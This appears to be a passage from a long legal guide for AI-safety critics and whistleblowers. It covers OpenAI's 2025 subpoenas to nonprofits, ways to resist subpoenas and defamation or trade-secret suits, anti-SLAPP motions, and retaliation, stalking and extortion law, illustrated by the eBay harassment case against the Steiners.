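In a federal case, a lawyer for either side can issue a subpoena in the court's name without asking a judge. The subpoena may therefore demand more than a judge would allow, but the recipient still has to comply or object. In September 2025 OpenAI told a federal judge that two associates of Elon Musk, Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall, had repeatedly failed to comply with its subpoenas for their messages, according to MLex (2025). They admitted some delays but said they were complying. A judge will normally order a slow recipient to comply promptly before considering penalties.

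### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI countersued, alleging harassment. In 2025, during that litigation, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists them as the Midas Project, Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. Encode had three full-time staff, and the Midas Project had one.

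Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received a subpoena addressed to him personally as well as one for Encode. His contained nine requests. thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post that is very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces them in full. They asked for:

- documents on any part Musk had played in Encode's founding, funding, lobbying or public statements;
- communications about OpenAI with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute;
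- the name of every Encode funder, with dates and amounts;
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it;
- all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI;
- documents on any involvement by Musk in an open letter to OpenAI;
- all documents about any bid to buy OpenAI.

The California Legislature was still debating SB 53 when Calvin received this request. OpenAI was lobbying on the bill, urging the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to answer similar requests about two other California bills.

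The requests could also have exposed people inside the industry. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, had co-published a 50-page report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. He later told the media outlet A More Perfect Union that OpenAI wanted to know which former employees his group had spoken to and what it had told them, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

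A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Calvin in August, as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded that the company's law firm had used its usual delivery service, that deputies often do this work part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery. In Oklahoma, a man from Smoking Gun Investigations knocked on Johnston's door while he was away, and Johnston eventually received the subpoenas by email. A visit from a deputy is alarming, but it doesn't mean that the police or a judge have sided with the company.

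### OpenAI's reasons and the nonprofits' answers

Kwon said Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing Encode. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, later described the aim as "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

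A company has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a rival is paying for a campaign against it, especially when it has accused that rival in court of harassment. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the subpoenaed groups, accepted this in comments that thezvi quotes. But he argued that the requests had to be narrow and have some factual basis. He pointed out that Encode's brief included funding information, and that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief.

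Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard, because lawyers for the two sides then negotiate over what the recipient will provide. That fairly describes how large companies fight each other, but it's a weaker defence when the recipient has one employee and must pay a lawyer to negotiate. The requests about Musk's money seem reasonable, at least in Encode's case, but OpenAI never gave a convincing reason for wanting every message about SB 53. Johnston said he would happily have answered a simple question about whether Musk funded him. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

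A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, at first let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid to buy the company. He reconsidered, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting, and on 29 August he blocked further discovery on the bid and on Meta's possible part in it until later in the case, as Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*.

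Calvin has cited the judge's criticism, but the ruling was about Musk's bid and didn't decide whether the nonprofits had to answer the subpoenas. It did weaken the case for asking Calvin about bids for OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, about five weeks after the ruling.

Calvin objected in writing, and Encode handed over no documents. He says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says that Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the time for discovery then ran out. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI let the matter drop. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. Field doesn't report what the other five groups handed over.

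Even critics who successfully object to a subpoena can face legal bills and trouble getting insurance. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he told Field.

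Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas on X "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He was probably right about the risk, because Section 1102.5 would have protected his posts no better than Jacob Coxon's.

### How to resist a subpoena

Someone who receives a federal subpoena for documents can send a written objection to the lawyer who issued it, without involving a judge or filing anything in court. The objection should say what is wrong with each request, for example that it is irrelevant to the case, covers private political messages, or seeks something the company could get from its actual opponent. The recipient then doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless a judge orders it. The company has to decide whether the documents are worth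 going to court over, and OpenAI apparently decided that Encode's weren't.

Most disputes end in negotiation. For example, a nonprofit with no connection to Musk might offer to say so in a sworn statement if OpenAI drops its other requests. Any deal should be in writing, and the recipient should keep all the disputed documents until the matter is over.

Meta contested a subpoena from OpenAI, objecting that it had not joined Musk's bid and that OpenAI should ask those who had (Rogelberg, 2025). OpenAI asked the judge to order Meta to produce the documents, a request Musk's lawyers also opposed (Malay Mail, 2025). The judge ruled against OpenAI on 29 August. A small charity could raise much the same objections, but might not be able to afford to argue them.

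Someone whose subpoena demands testimony has to reach an agreement with the lawyers or file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. A written objection isn't enough. A federal judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that allows too little time, demands privileged information or imposes an undue burden. The recipient normally files the motion where they are supposed to comply, so Johnston could have gone to a judge in Oklahoma.

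Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who used to work at OpenAI, filed a motion to quash after plaintiffs suing OpenAI subpoenaed him for a deposition. The *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025) argues that he had no unique information, that the plaintiffs hadn't tried to get the same facts from OpenAI, and that testifying would be an undue burden given his personal responsibilities. As a fallback, it requests a protective order requiring the plaintiffs to question OpenAI first and limiting the length and subject of his testimony.

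A protective order can also restrict who sees the documents. If a watchdog has to hand over messages from a company's staff, for example, the judge can let the company's outside lawyers read them but not its executives. This protects a source much less than not producing the messages would, but it may be the best protection available.

Federal rules require lawyers to avoid putting undue burdens on the people they subpoena, and a judge who orders someone outside the case to produce documents must protect them from significant expense. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that $20,000 was significant for a women's rights group subpoenaed in somebody else's case. The rule covers the cost of complying, such as searching files, but generally not the cost of fighting the subpoena. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good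 faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

### Political association and anonymous speech

Unlike most witnesses, an advocacy group can object that a demand for its members' or donors' names violates the constitutional right to freedom of association. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of a civil rights organisation whose members had faced reprisals. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. A demand for the names of all of a small nonprofit's funders raises the same concern, since donors may stop giving if they expect a powerful company to learn who they are.

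The Ninth Circuit applied this principle to a lawsuit in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), where opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage wanted internal messages from the campaign that supported the ban. A group must first show that disclosure would probably deter people from taking part. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that its request is carefully tailored. OpenAI would have struggled to meet that test with its request for everything about SB 53.

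*Perry* protected messages among the core group who planned the campaign. Calvin's messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees went to people outside Encode, so they might have had less protection. The Ninth Circuit has extended the journalist's privilege to the author of an investigative book, so a group that interviews insiders for a published report may also be able to claim it. An employee who talks to a watchdog still runs the risk that a company will later ask for the messages.

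The First Amendment also protects anonymous speech, but a critic's email provider or social media company usually knows the critic's identity. Fredric Eshelman, a wealthy pharmaceutical executive, tried to make Google identify an anonymous critic. He used a federal statute meant for gathering evidence for foreign proceedings, although he and the critic were both American. According to ACLU NorCal, the civil liberties group that represented the critic with Public Citizen, the court first granted Eshelman's request but made Google notify the critic and gave Google and the critic 30 days to object.

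The critic's lawyers moved to quash the subpoena on 21 June 2023. They argued that Eshelman had not met the test for unmasking a speaker and that the foreign-evidence statute didn't authorise what he was doing. Under California's usual test, a defamation plaintiff who wants to unmask a critic must produce evidence for each part of the claim that they can reasonably be expected to prove at that stage. Eshelman withdrew the subpoena and dropped the case two weeks later.

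No judge ruled on those arguments because he withdrew, so the case is more useful as an example of tactics than as a precedent. The court's requirement that Google notify the critic also mattered, because without it Google might have disclosed the name before anybody could object. A person who gets a message from a provider about a subpoena should treat the date in it as a real deadline.

### Defamation suits

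A company that sues for defamation must prove that the critic published a false statement of fact about it, that the statement harmed its reputation, and that the critic was at fault. A leading AI developer will probably count as a public figure in a debate about the safety of its models. It would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the critic knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The Supreme Court set this standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures.

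Jacob Coxon's remark that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" would be almost impossible to sue over, because no evidence could prove it false. But evidence could disprove a post stating that a company never ran a particular safety test. Suppose a critic publishes the San Francisco engineer's claim about the missing biologists, who had in fact used another firm's computers. The post would be false, but a critic who trusted a credible insider would normally have a good defence. If the company then sent a demand letter with the biologists' contract and results attached, a critic who repeated the claim after reading them would be taking a serious risk.

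Companies sometimes have good reason to sue. A false report that a developer covered up a death could drive away customers, and a public denial may not repair the damage. In California, the company generally has one year from publication to sue for defamation. California law bars defamation claims over most statements people make to a government agency to prompt an investigation, so the same allegation is usually much safer in a complaint to the Attorney General than in a post on X.

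### California's anti-SLAPP motion

A "strategic lawsuit against public participation", or SLAPP, is a lawsuit that makes speaking out expensive whether or not the suit succeeds. Section 425.16 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a defendant ask the judge to strike the claim early in the case, normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. A post about whether an AI model is dangerous should easily meet that requirement. The company suing must then show, with evidence it could use at trial, that its claim has at least minimal merit.

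The motion pauses discovery until the judge rules on it, though the judge can allow particular requests for good cause. This pause may be the most valuable part for a critic who has spoken to insiders, because the company can't use a weak lawsuit to read the critic's messages. A defendant who wins the motion also recovers attorney's fees, while one who loses pays the company's fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant to cause delay.

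These advantages are smaller in federal court. The Ninth Circuit applies the California statute to state-law claims but not to federal ones, so a defendant can't use the motion against a claim under the federal trade-secret statute. If the motion disputes the company's evidence, the judge must usually allow discovery before ruling. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant who loses the motion can't appeal immediately, although California's own courts allow immediate appeals. The federal appeals court in New York doesn't apply California's statute. Most states now have an anti-SLAPP law, but these laws vary a lot, and Congress hasn't passed one.

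The motion also doesn't work against most subpoenas, because it strikes claims and a subpoena makes no claim against the person who receives it. A California appeals court ruled this way in 2008, after a rabbi sought the identities of anonymous bloggers. The Legislature responded by requiring some people who try and fail to unmask an online speaker with a California subpoena to pay the speaker's legal fees. The requirement applies when the lawsuit is outside California's own courts and the plaintiff can't produce basic evidence for the claim.

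The motion may also fail if the critic signed a non-disparagement clause. If the company can produce the signed agreement and the critical post, it has probably shown that its claim has minimal merit. The California Supreme Court said in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002) that someone who validly promises not to speak has in effect waived the statute's protection for breaking that promise. The critic can still argue that the promise was never valid, for instance because it would prevent them from reporting a crime. If the contract sends the dispute to arbitration, there may be no judge to hear the motion.

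### Trade-secret suits and xAI's case against OpenAI

To win a trade-secret case, a company must show that the information qualifies as a trade secret and that the defendant wrongly acquired, used or disclosed it. Someone who never worked for the company can be liable for publishing a secret they knew an employee had leaked in breach of a duty of confidentiality. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials doesn't cover publication. But American judges are reluctant to forbid publication. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a car enthusiast from posting Ford's internal documents online, even though the enthusiast had probably broken trade-secret law.

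The best-known recent case in AI is about competition rather than criticism. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken source code and other confidential information to their new jobs there. xAI's interest is understandable, because code that is very expensive to write can fit on a laptop, and a rival that obtains it avoids that expense. If courts offered no remedy, companies would probably guard information even more closely from their own staff, including those who do safety checks.

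OpenAI filed its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike Allegations* (2025) in xAI's trade secrets lawsuit on 2 October. Judge Rita Lin granted the dismissal in February 2026 but let xAI try again. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote, as quoted in NC Lawyers Weekly (2026). xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

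xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, which is close to what the nonprofits had said about OpenAI's subpoenas five months earlier. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). Her reasoning should help critics as well, because a company that sues on suspicion alone has no right to keep the case open while it looks for proof.

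The amended complaint focused on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed it on 15 June because xAI had still not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take xAI's secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. She did not let xAI amend its complaint again. The ruling came about a month after Musk lost his own lawsuit against OpenAI, the case that led to the subpoenas, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026).

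The decision cleared OpenAI, but it didn't rule out that an employee took something. xAI had sued Li separately, and a company can have a strong claim against the person who copied a file but none against the new employer. Engineers who change jobs can reduce their legal risk by leaving files behind and keeping confidential details out of interviews and presentations. They are free to use their general skill and experience in the new job.

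### When a lawsuit is itself retaliation

A company can still sue a whistleblower it can no longer dismiss. A lawsuit can count as an adverse action, because the prospect of paying for a defence would deter many people from reporting. But the Constitution protects the right to go to court, so judges are wary of punishing a company for suing.

The leading case is *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983). An Arizona restaurant dismissed a waitress who had tried to organise a union, and when she and others picketed, it sued them for libel and other wrongs. The US Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could not halt a well-founded lawsuit, even if the employer would not have filed it without a wish to retaliate. A federal appeals court took a similar approach in *Darveau v. Detecon* (2008), where an employer sued a former employee who had claimed overtime. The court let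 his retaliation claim proceed because he alleged that the employer had a retaliatory motive and no reasonable basis for its suit.

Suppose two engineers each report their company to California's Attorney General for making a false safety statement, and the company sues both of them a week later. The first had copied the code for an unreleased model onto a personal drive, so the company has a reasonable basis to sue, and the engineer will probably have to defend the suit on the merits, however suspicious the timing. The company accuses the second of disclosing a "secret" that it had already published on its own website. That claim is baseless, and its timing is good evidence of retaliation.

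It's less clear how Section 1102.5 and SB 53 apply when a company sues a former employee, because both mainly refer to employees. Dodd-Frank expressly forbids threatening or harassing a whistleblower, "directly or indirectly", so someone who reported to the SEC has a better argument that a baseless suit, or even a letter threatening one, is unlawful.

When a worker sues in California over a retaliatory lawsuit, the company can file an anti-SLAPP motion against the worker, because filing a lawsuit is itself a protected activity. The worker then needs evidence for the claim before discovery, and has to pay the company's legal fees if the motion succeeds. The company can file the same motion against a claim for malicious prosecution. A person can bring that claim only after defeating the original suit, and must prove that the company had no probable cause and acted with malice. It's often safer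 to raise the retaliation as part of the defence and seek legal fees in the original case.

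## Police, prosecutors and restraining orders

Police deal with suspected crimes and immediate danger. They can do little about a dismissal, a cancelled share grant or a lawsuit, even an unfair one, because labour regulators and civil courts handle those. A subpoena is rarely a police matter either, even when an officer delivers it, as a deputy did to Nathan Calvin. Anyone in immediate danger should call 911 without first working out which law applies.

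### Threats, stalking and published addresses

Most angry messages aren't crimes. Under section 422 of California's Penal Code, a prosecutor must prove that someone threatened a crime that would kill or seriously injure a person, and meant the words as a threat. The threat must be clear, immediate and specific enough to suggest that the speaker is serious, and it must put the victim in reasonable and lasting fear. The threat can be a crime even if the speaker never planned to carry it out.

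Sending a critic the message "I hope someone shuts you up" would probably not be a crime, but telling her what time she leaves her office and promising to be waiting with a gun probably would be, if she took the threat seriously. Federal law also bans interstate threats to injure or kidnap someone, which can include threats sent online. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that speakers can be convicted for threats only if they at least consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would see their words as threatening violence.

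Stalking involves repeated conduct. In California, a prosecutor must prove that someone repeatedly followed or harassed a person and made a credible threat, intending to make that person fear for their safety. A pattern of behaviour can imply the threat, such as sending the victim a photograph of their front door every morning. Federal law doesn't require a threat. It applies when someone crosses state lines, or repeatedly uses the mail or the internet, intending to harass or intimidate a person, and behaves in a way that would reasonably be expected to cause substantial emotional distress.

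Publishing a critic's home address can be a crime in California. Section 653.2 of the Penal Code applies when someone posts the address electronically without consent, intending to make the victim afraid and to get other people to imminently harass or hurt the victim. The post must also be likely to have that effect. Someone who adds "pay her a visit tonight" is much easier to prosecute than someone who posts a property record during an argument. The offence is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail. Since 2025, victims have also been able to sue people who publish their details in order to harm them.

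### Break-ins, account intrusion and witness intimidation

In California, burglary means entering a building intending to steal something or commit a felony. The intruder doesn't have to break a lock or take anything. Someone who enters a home without permission but with no such intention commits a lesser offence.

State and federal laws forbid unauthorised access to computers and accounts. A company can usually search its own laptops and work accounts, so an employee whose manager has read her work messages probably has no crime to report. She probably would have one if the manager used a password saved on her returned laptop to open her personal email.

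California also makes it a crime to maliciously try to stop a victim or witness from reporting a crime or testifying. Federal law covers threats, intimidation and deception meant to keep information about a federal crime from federal investigators. No case has to exist yet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1720*. A manager who tells an engineer that her family will suffer if she calls the FBI may therefore have committed a crime even before an investigation has begun. A routine reminder about her confidentiality agreement would not normally be a crime.

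### When a legal threat becomes extortion

Threatening to sue someone unless they pay is lawful, and many civil disputes begin this way. Extortion in California means using wrongful threats to obtain money or something else of value. Examples include threatening to accuse someone of a crime, expose a secret or report their immigration status. Sending a threatening letter for this purpose is a crime even if the recipient never pays.

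Reporting a crime and asking for a settlement can each be lawful, but offering to stay silent about the crime in exchange for money is extortion, even if the accusation is true. It's less clear whether a company commits extortion by demanding that a critic delete a post, because prosecutors would have to show that the deletion counts as something of value.

The leading case is *Flatley v. Mauro*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2006. Dean Mauro, a lawyer, wrote to the dancer Michael Flatley on behalf of a woman who said Flatley had raped her. According to Past Paper Hero's summary of the case, Mauro threatened in the letter to publicise the accusation and to contact tax, immigration and law enforcement agencies unless Flatley paid. In later calls to Flatley's lawyers, Mauro demanded a seven-figure sum. Flatley refused and sued Mauro for extortion.

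Mauro filed an anti-SLAPP motion, arguing that the letter was a settlement offer and therefore protected. The court held that the letter and calls were extortion as a matter of law, and that the anti-SLAPP statute doesn't protect illegal conduct of that kind. It gave weight to Mauro's threats to expose tax and immigration offences unrelated to the alleged rape. But it also said that the facts were extreme, and that an aggressive letter isn't necessarily extortion just because it threatens a lawsuit, a report to the authorities or publicity.

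Later decisions have depended on how closely the threat relates to the dispute. In the California Court of Appeal's *Flickinger v. Finwall* (2022), a lawyer warned a man that suing would bring out evidence of bribes from his employer's Chinese suppliers. The court treated the warning as protected because it was "reasonably connected" to the claims, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. By contrast, Hinshaw's *Extortionate Demand Letter Not Protected by Anti-SLAPP Statute* describes a case in which an employer's lawyer told a former employee to repay more than $75,000 or be reported to public agencies, and the courts let the employee's extortion claim go ahead.

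Whistleblowers can also commit extortion. In *Stenehjem v. Sareen* (2014), a former employee seeking a settlement threatened to report an executive to federal authorities under the False Claims Act. The message containing the threat didn't name a sum, but the court read it together with his other messages, which did ask for money. It also noted that the alleged fraud was "entirely unrelated" to any injury he had suffered. In another case, an employee's lawyer threatened in a series of emails to reveal a company's alleged crimes to its merger partner, and the California Court of Appeal let the company sue the lawyer for extortion. Severson & Werson report that the disclosure to the partner was itself privileged, although the lawyer couldn't demand money for withholding it.

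An engineer negotiating severance should therefore never offer to keep quiet about a crime in exchange for money. She can report the danger to the Attorney General and separately tell the company that she will sue for retaliation. If the company's lawyer threatens her with criminal or administrative charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute, she can also complain to the State Bar, because California forbids lawyers to make such threats.

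### The eBay case

The clearest American example of a company's staff committing crimes against critics is from 2019. Ina and David Steiner, a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, ran EcommerceBytes, a website and newsletter about online selling that often covered eBay. Most of the account below comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. eBay Inc*. eBay later admitted the relevant facts.

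That May, EcommerceBytes reported that eBay's chief executive had commissioned a replica of a New York pub on the company's campus. eBay's chief communications officer told a colleague that Ina Steiner "needs to be crushed". A public relations consultant suggested two lawful responses, pushing her articles down the search results with friendlier ones or closing the couple's accounts for breaking eBay's terms, but eBay did neither.

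On 1 August she published an article about eBay's lawsuit against Amazon. Thirty-three minutes later eBay's chief executive texted the communications chief that if they were ever going to "take her down", this was the time. The communications chief passed this to Jim Baugh, the company's head of safety and security, and told him a few days later, "I want to see ashes."

Baugh and six others then spent much of August harassing the couple. They ordered live spiders, fly larvae, cockroaches, a funeral wreath, a bloody pig mask and a book about surviving the death of a spouse for delivery to the Steiners' home. They had pornographic magazines in David Steiner's name sent to his neighbours. They used fake Twitter accounts to send Ina Steiner abuse and then to publish her address. They also posted an advertisement inviting strangers to the house for sex. Under a plan they called the "White Knight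 Strategy", Brian Gilbert, a retired police captain on the team, would offer the couple eBay's help against the harassment to win their goodwill.

On 15 August, Baugh and two colleagues flew to Boston to put a GPS tracker on the Steiners' car. The car was locked in the garage, so one of them bought tools to break in. They followed David Steiner around Natick in a rented van, but the Steiners noticed and told the local police.

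The police learned that Veronica Zea, an eBay contractor, had rented one of the cars. On 20 August a detective emailed eBay to ask for help, and the next day a detective went to Zea's hotel. Officers also looked into the prepaid card used to buy pizzas sent to the house at 4:30 a.m. eBay's general counsel opened an internal investigation. Gilbert lied to the detectives, Baugh lied to eBay's investigators, and members of the team wiped their phones. This added obstruction to the original crimes, and the FBI and federal prosecutors took over. eBay had dismissed the employees involved by the time prosecutors charged the first six people in June 2020, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *7 former eBay employees charged in harassment campaign against journalists*.

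All seven pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Defendant in eBay Cyberstalking Case Sentenced* lists their sentences:

| Person | Job | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Baugh | Senior director of safety and security | 57 months in prison |
| David Harville | Director of global resiliency | 24 months in prison |
| Philip Cooke | Security manager | 18 months in prison and 12 months of home confinement |
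| Stephanie Popp | Intelligence manager | 12 months in prison |
| Stephanie Stockwell | Intelligence manager | One year of home confinement |
| Veronica Zea | Contract analyst | One year of home confinement |
| Brian Gilbert | Security manager | Time served and a $20,000 fine |

Gilbert had spent one day in jail. Prosecutors didn't ask for more because he had terminal cancer, according to Law&Crime.

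In January 2024 prosecutors charged eBay itself with six felonies, including stalking and witness tampering. The company agreed to pay $3 million, the most the law allowed, and to accept an independent monitor for three years. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the company committed no more crimes in that time and showed them and the monitor that it was obeying the law. They never charged the chief executive or the communications chief.

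The Steiners' civil suit cost eBay far more. They sued in July 2021, and a settlement reached in February 2026 fell through in June. *eBay will pay nearly $50 million after employees reportedly sent a Massachusetts couple threats and insects* (Willingham, 2026) describes the new settlement the parties agreed in July. The couple receive $48.7 million, of which $46.15 million comes from eBay, $2 million from its former chief executive, Devin Wenig, and the rest from two other former executives. Another $7 million goes to charity. The deal has no confidentiality clause, so the Steiners can talk about what happened to them.

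Few victims can expect a result like this. The local police took the Steiners' complaint seriously. The team repeatedly drove rented cars past the house, and Zea had rented a car in her own name, which gave detectives a lead within days. Senior executives had also put their anger in writing. Most people who are threatened online can show the police only an anonymous account, with nothing connecting it to a company. Even with this evidence, it took the Steiners almost seven years to get compensation.

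### Retaliation as a crime

Firing a whistleblower is normally a civil wrong, but it can be a federal crime. Section 1513(e) of Title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, makes it a crime to knowingly harm a person, including by "interference with the lawful employment or livelihood" of that person, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, according to the US Code's *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant*.

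Several conditions make it narrow. The information must be true and must concern a federal offence, so warning about a danger that breaks no law doesn't count, and neither does reporting only a breach of SB 53. The recipient must be a federal officer who investigates or prosecutes crimes, or someone acting for the federal government in that role. An FBI agent clearly qualifies, but a manager or a journalist doesn't. It is less clear whether a lawyer at the SEC or the FTC does, because those agencies bring civil cases. Prosecutors must also prove the intent to retaliate beyond reasonable doubt, so the contributing-factor test and the 90-day presumption don't help.

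Harms other than firing can also count as retaliation. McHugh (2015), in *United States of America v. Leslie Lyle Camick*, upheld the conviction of a man who had retaliated by filing a lawsuit. Camick had lived in the United States under his dead brother's name. After prosecutors charged him with fraud and he learned that his former partner would be a witness, he sued her over an old police report about a truck. A court dismissed the suit. The appeals court held that the jury could infer retaliation from the suit's timing and weakness.

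The decision is weak support for prosecuting a company that sues an employee for talking to the FBI. One of the three judges dissented, pointing out that Camick had complained about the truck report long before he was charged. Camick had also withdrawn his argument that the conviction violated his right to go to court, so the judges didn't decide that question, which a company would certainly raise.

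Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant* uses federal records to count 16 prosecutions and 12 convictions in the first six months of the 2026 fiscal year. Those figures cover all of section 1513, including the killing of witnesses, so the number involving someone's job must be smaller.

A whistleblower can't bring a criminal charge under section 1513(e) but can sometimes use the section in a civil suit. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court let a whistleblower sue under the racketeering statute over retaliation covered by the section, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Find the Federal Law That Works*. The racketeering statute triples damages, but the plaintiff has to prove a pattern of related crimes, which one dismissal is unlikely to establish.

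Section 1103 of California's Labor Code also makes it a misdemeanour to violate the chapter that contains Section 1102.5. An individual can get up to a year in county jail and a fine of up to $1,000, and a company can be fined up to $5,000. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a different chapter, so the penalty doesn't apply to them. Such prosecutions seem to be very rare, and the fine would be trivial for a large AI developer, though a manager might take the prospect of a criminal record more seriously.

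### Restraining orders

An applicant for a civil harassment restraining order in California must show violence, a credible threat of violence, or a series of acts that seriously alarm or harass them and serve no legitimate purpose. For a series of acts, they must also show that they suffered substantial emotional distress and that a reasonable person would have too.

The procedure is fairly quick:

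1. The applicant fills in the court's forms, describes what happened under penalty of perjury, and attaches evidence such as messages, photographs and police reports. There is no filing fee if the application alleges violence, a credible threat of violence or stalking.
2. A judge decides on a temporary order the same day or the next court day, often without hearing the other side. The applicant needs reasonable proof of harassment and must show that great or irreparable harm would otherwise follow.
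3. Another adult delivers the papers to the person named in them.
4. The court holds a hearing, usually within 21 days. To get a longer order, the applicant must prove harassment by clear and convincing evidence.

The longer order can last up to five years, and a judge can renew it for up to five more. It also bars the person it names from having guns. Breaking it is a crime, so the police can make an arrest for conduct that might not have been criminal without the order. The court may award legal fees to the winner, so someone who applies on weak evidence risks having to pay the other side's. Somebody also has to serve the papers on a real person, which is a problem for an applicant who doesn't know who is behind an anonymous account.

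A restraining order can't stop lawful criticism. Suppose a stranger who hates a safety researcher's views writes forty posts a day calling her a fraud and also keeps turning up outside her home. A judge can order him to stay away from the house and stop messaging her. The posts are mostly protected speech, and the judge can't ban them just because they upset the researcher. A restraining order also won't stop a company from suing her or sending subpoenas.

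Companies can also seek restraining orders. In California, an employer can request a workplace order on behalf of an employee who has faced violence, a credible threat or, since 2025, harassment. This sensibly protects staff whom a protester has threatened, but a company could also apply for an order against someone who has only held up a sign outside its office. The judge cannot prohibit constitutionally protected speech, and the critic can respond with an anti-SLAPP motion.

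In a federal criminal case, the prosecutor can also ask a judge to forbid harassment of a witness. The witness can't apply directly and has to persuade the prosecutor to do it. According to McHugh, another appeals court has accepted that a lawsuit can count as harassment for this purpose.

### Making a police report

Local police are usually the right place to report a threat, a break-in or someone watching a house. The FBI is a better choice for a hacked account or for threats from another state. Someone who isn't sure can report to both. The Steiners started with their local police, who traced the car.

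Officers deal with many vague complaints, so a report should make it easy to see what crime may have happened. It should include:

- a short list of events in order, with dates, times and places;
- the exact words of any threat, and the account, number or address it came from;
- the names of witnesses, and any vehicle or number plate;
- the reason for any suspicion about who is responsible, kept separate from what the person saw.

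Originals matter more than copies because an email contains routing information that a screenshot leaves out, and a parcel may carry a fingerprint or a payment record. Posts can disappear, so the person should save the link and the full page as well as a screenshot. They should also ask for the case number and the officer's name, and quote the number in every later report. Police may then see the incidents as stalking rather than as unrelated pranks.

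California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation, including a phone call, without everyone's consent. One exception lets a participant record the conversation to gather evidence of certain crimes, including extortion and violent felonies, that they reasonably believe the other person is committing.

An employee can also tell the company's security team, but that shouldn't replace a police report. Gilbert, an eBay employee, called the Steiners to offer help.

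Police don't have to investigate. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a woman had no constitutional right to have police enforce a restraining order against her husband, who had taken and then killed their three daughters. California law also generally protects police from lawsuits for failing to make an arrest or provide protection. If an officer does nothing, the victim can ask for a supervisor, go to the district attorney or apply for a restraining order.

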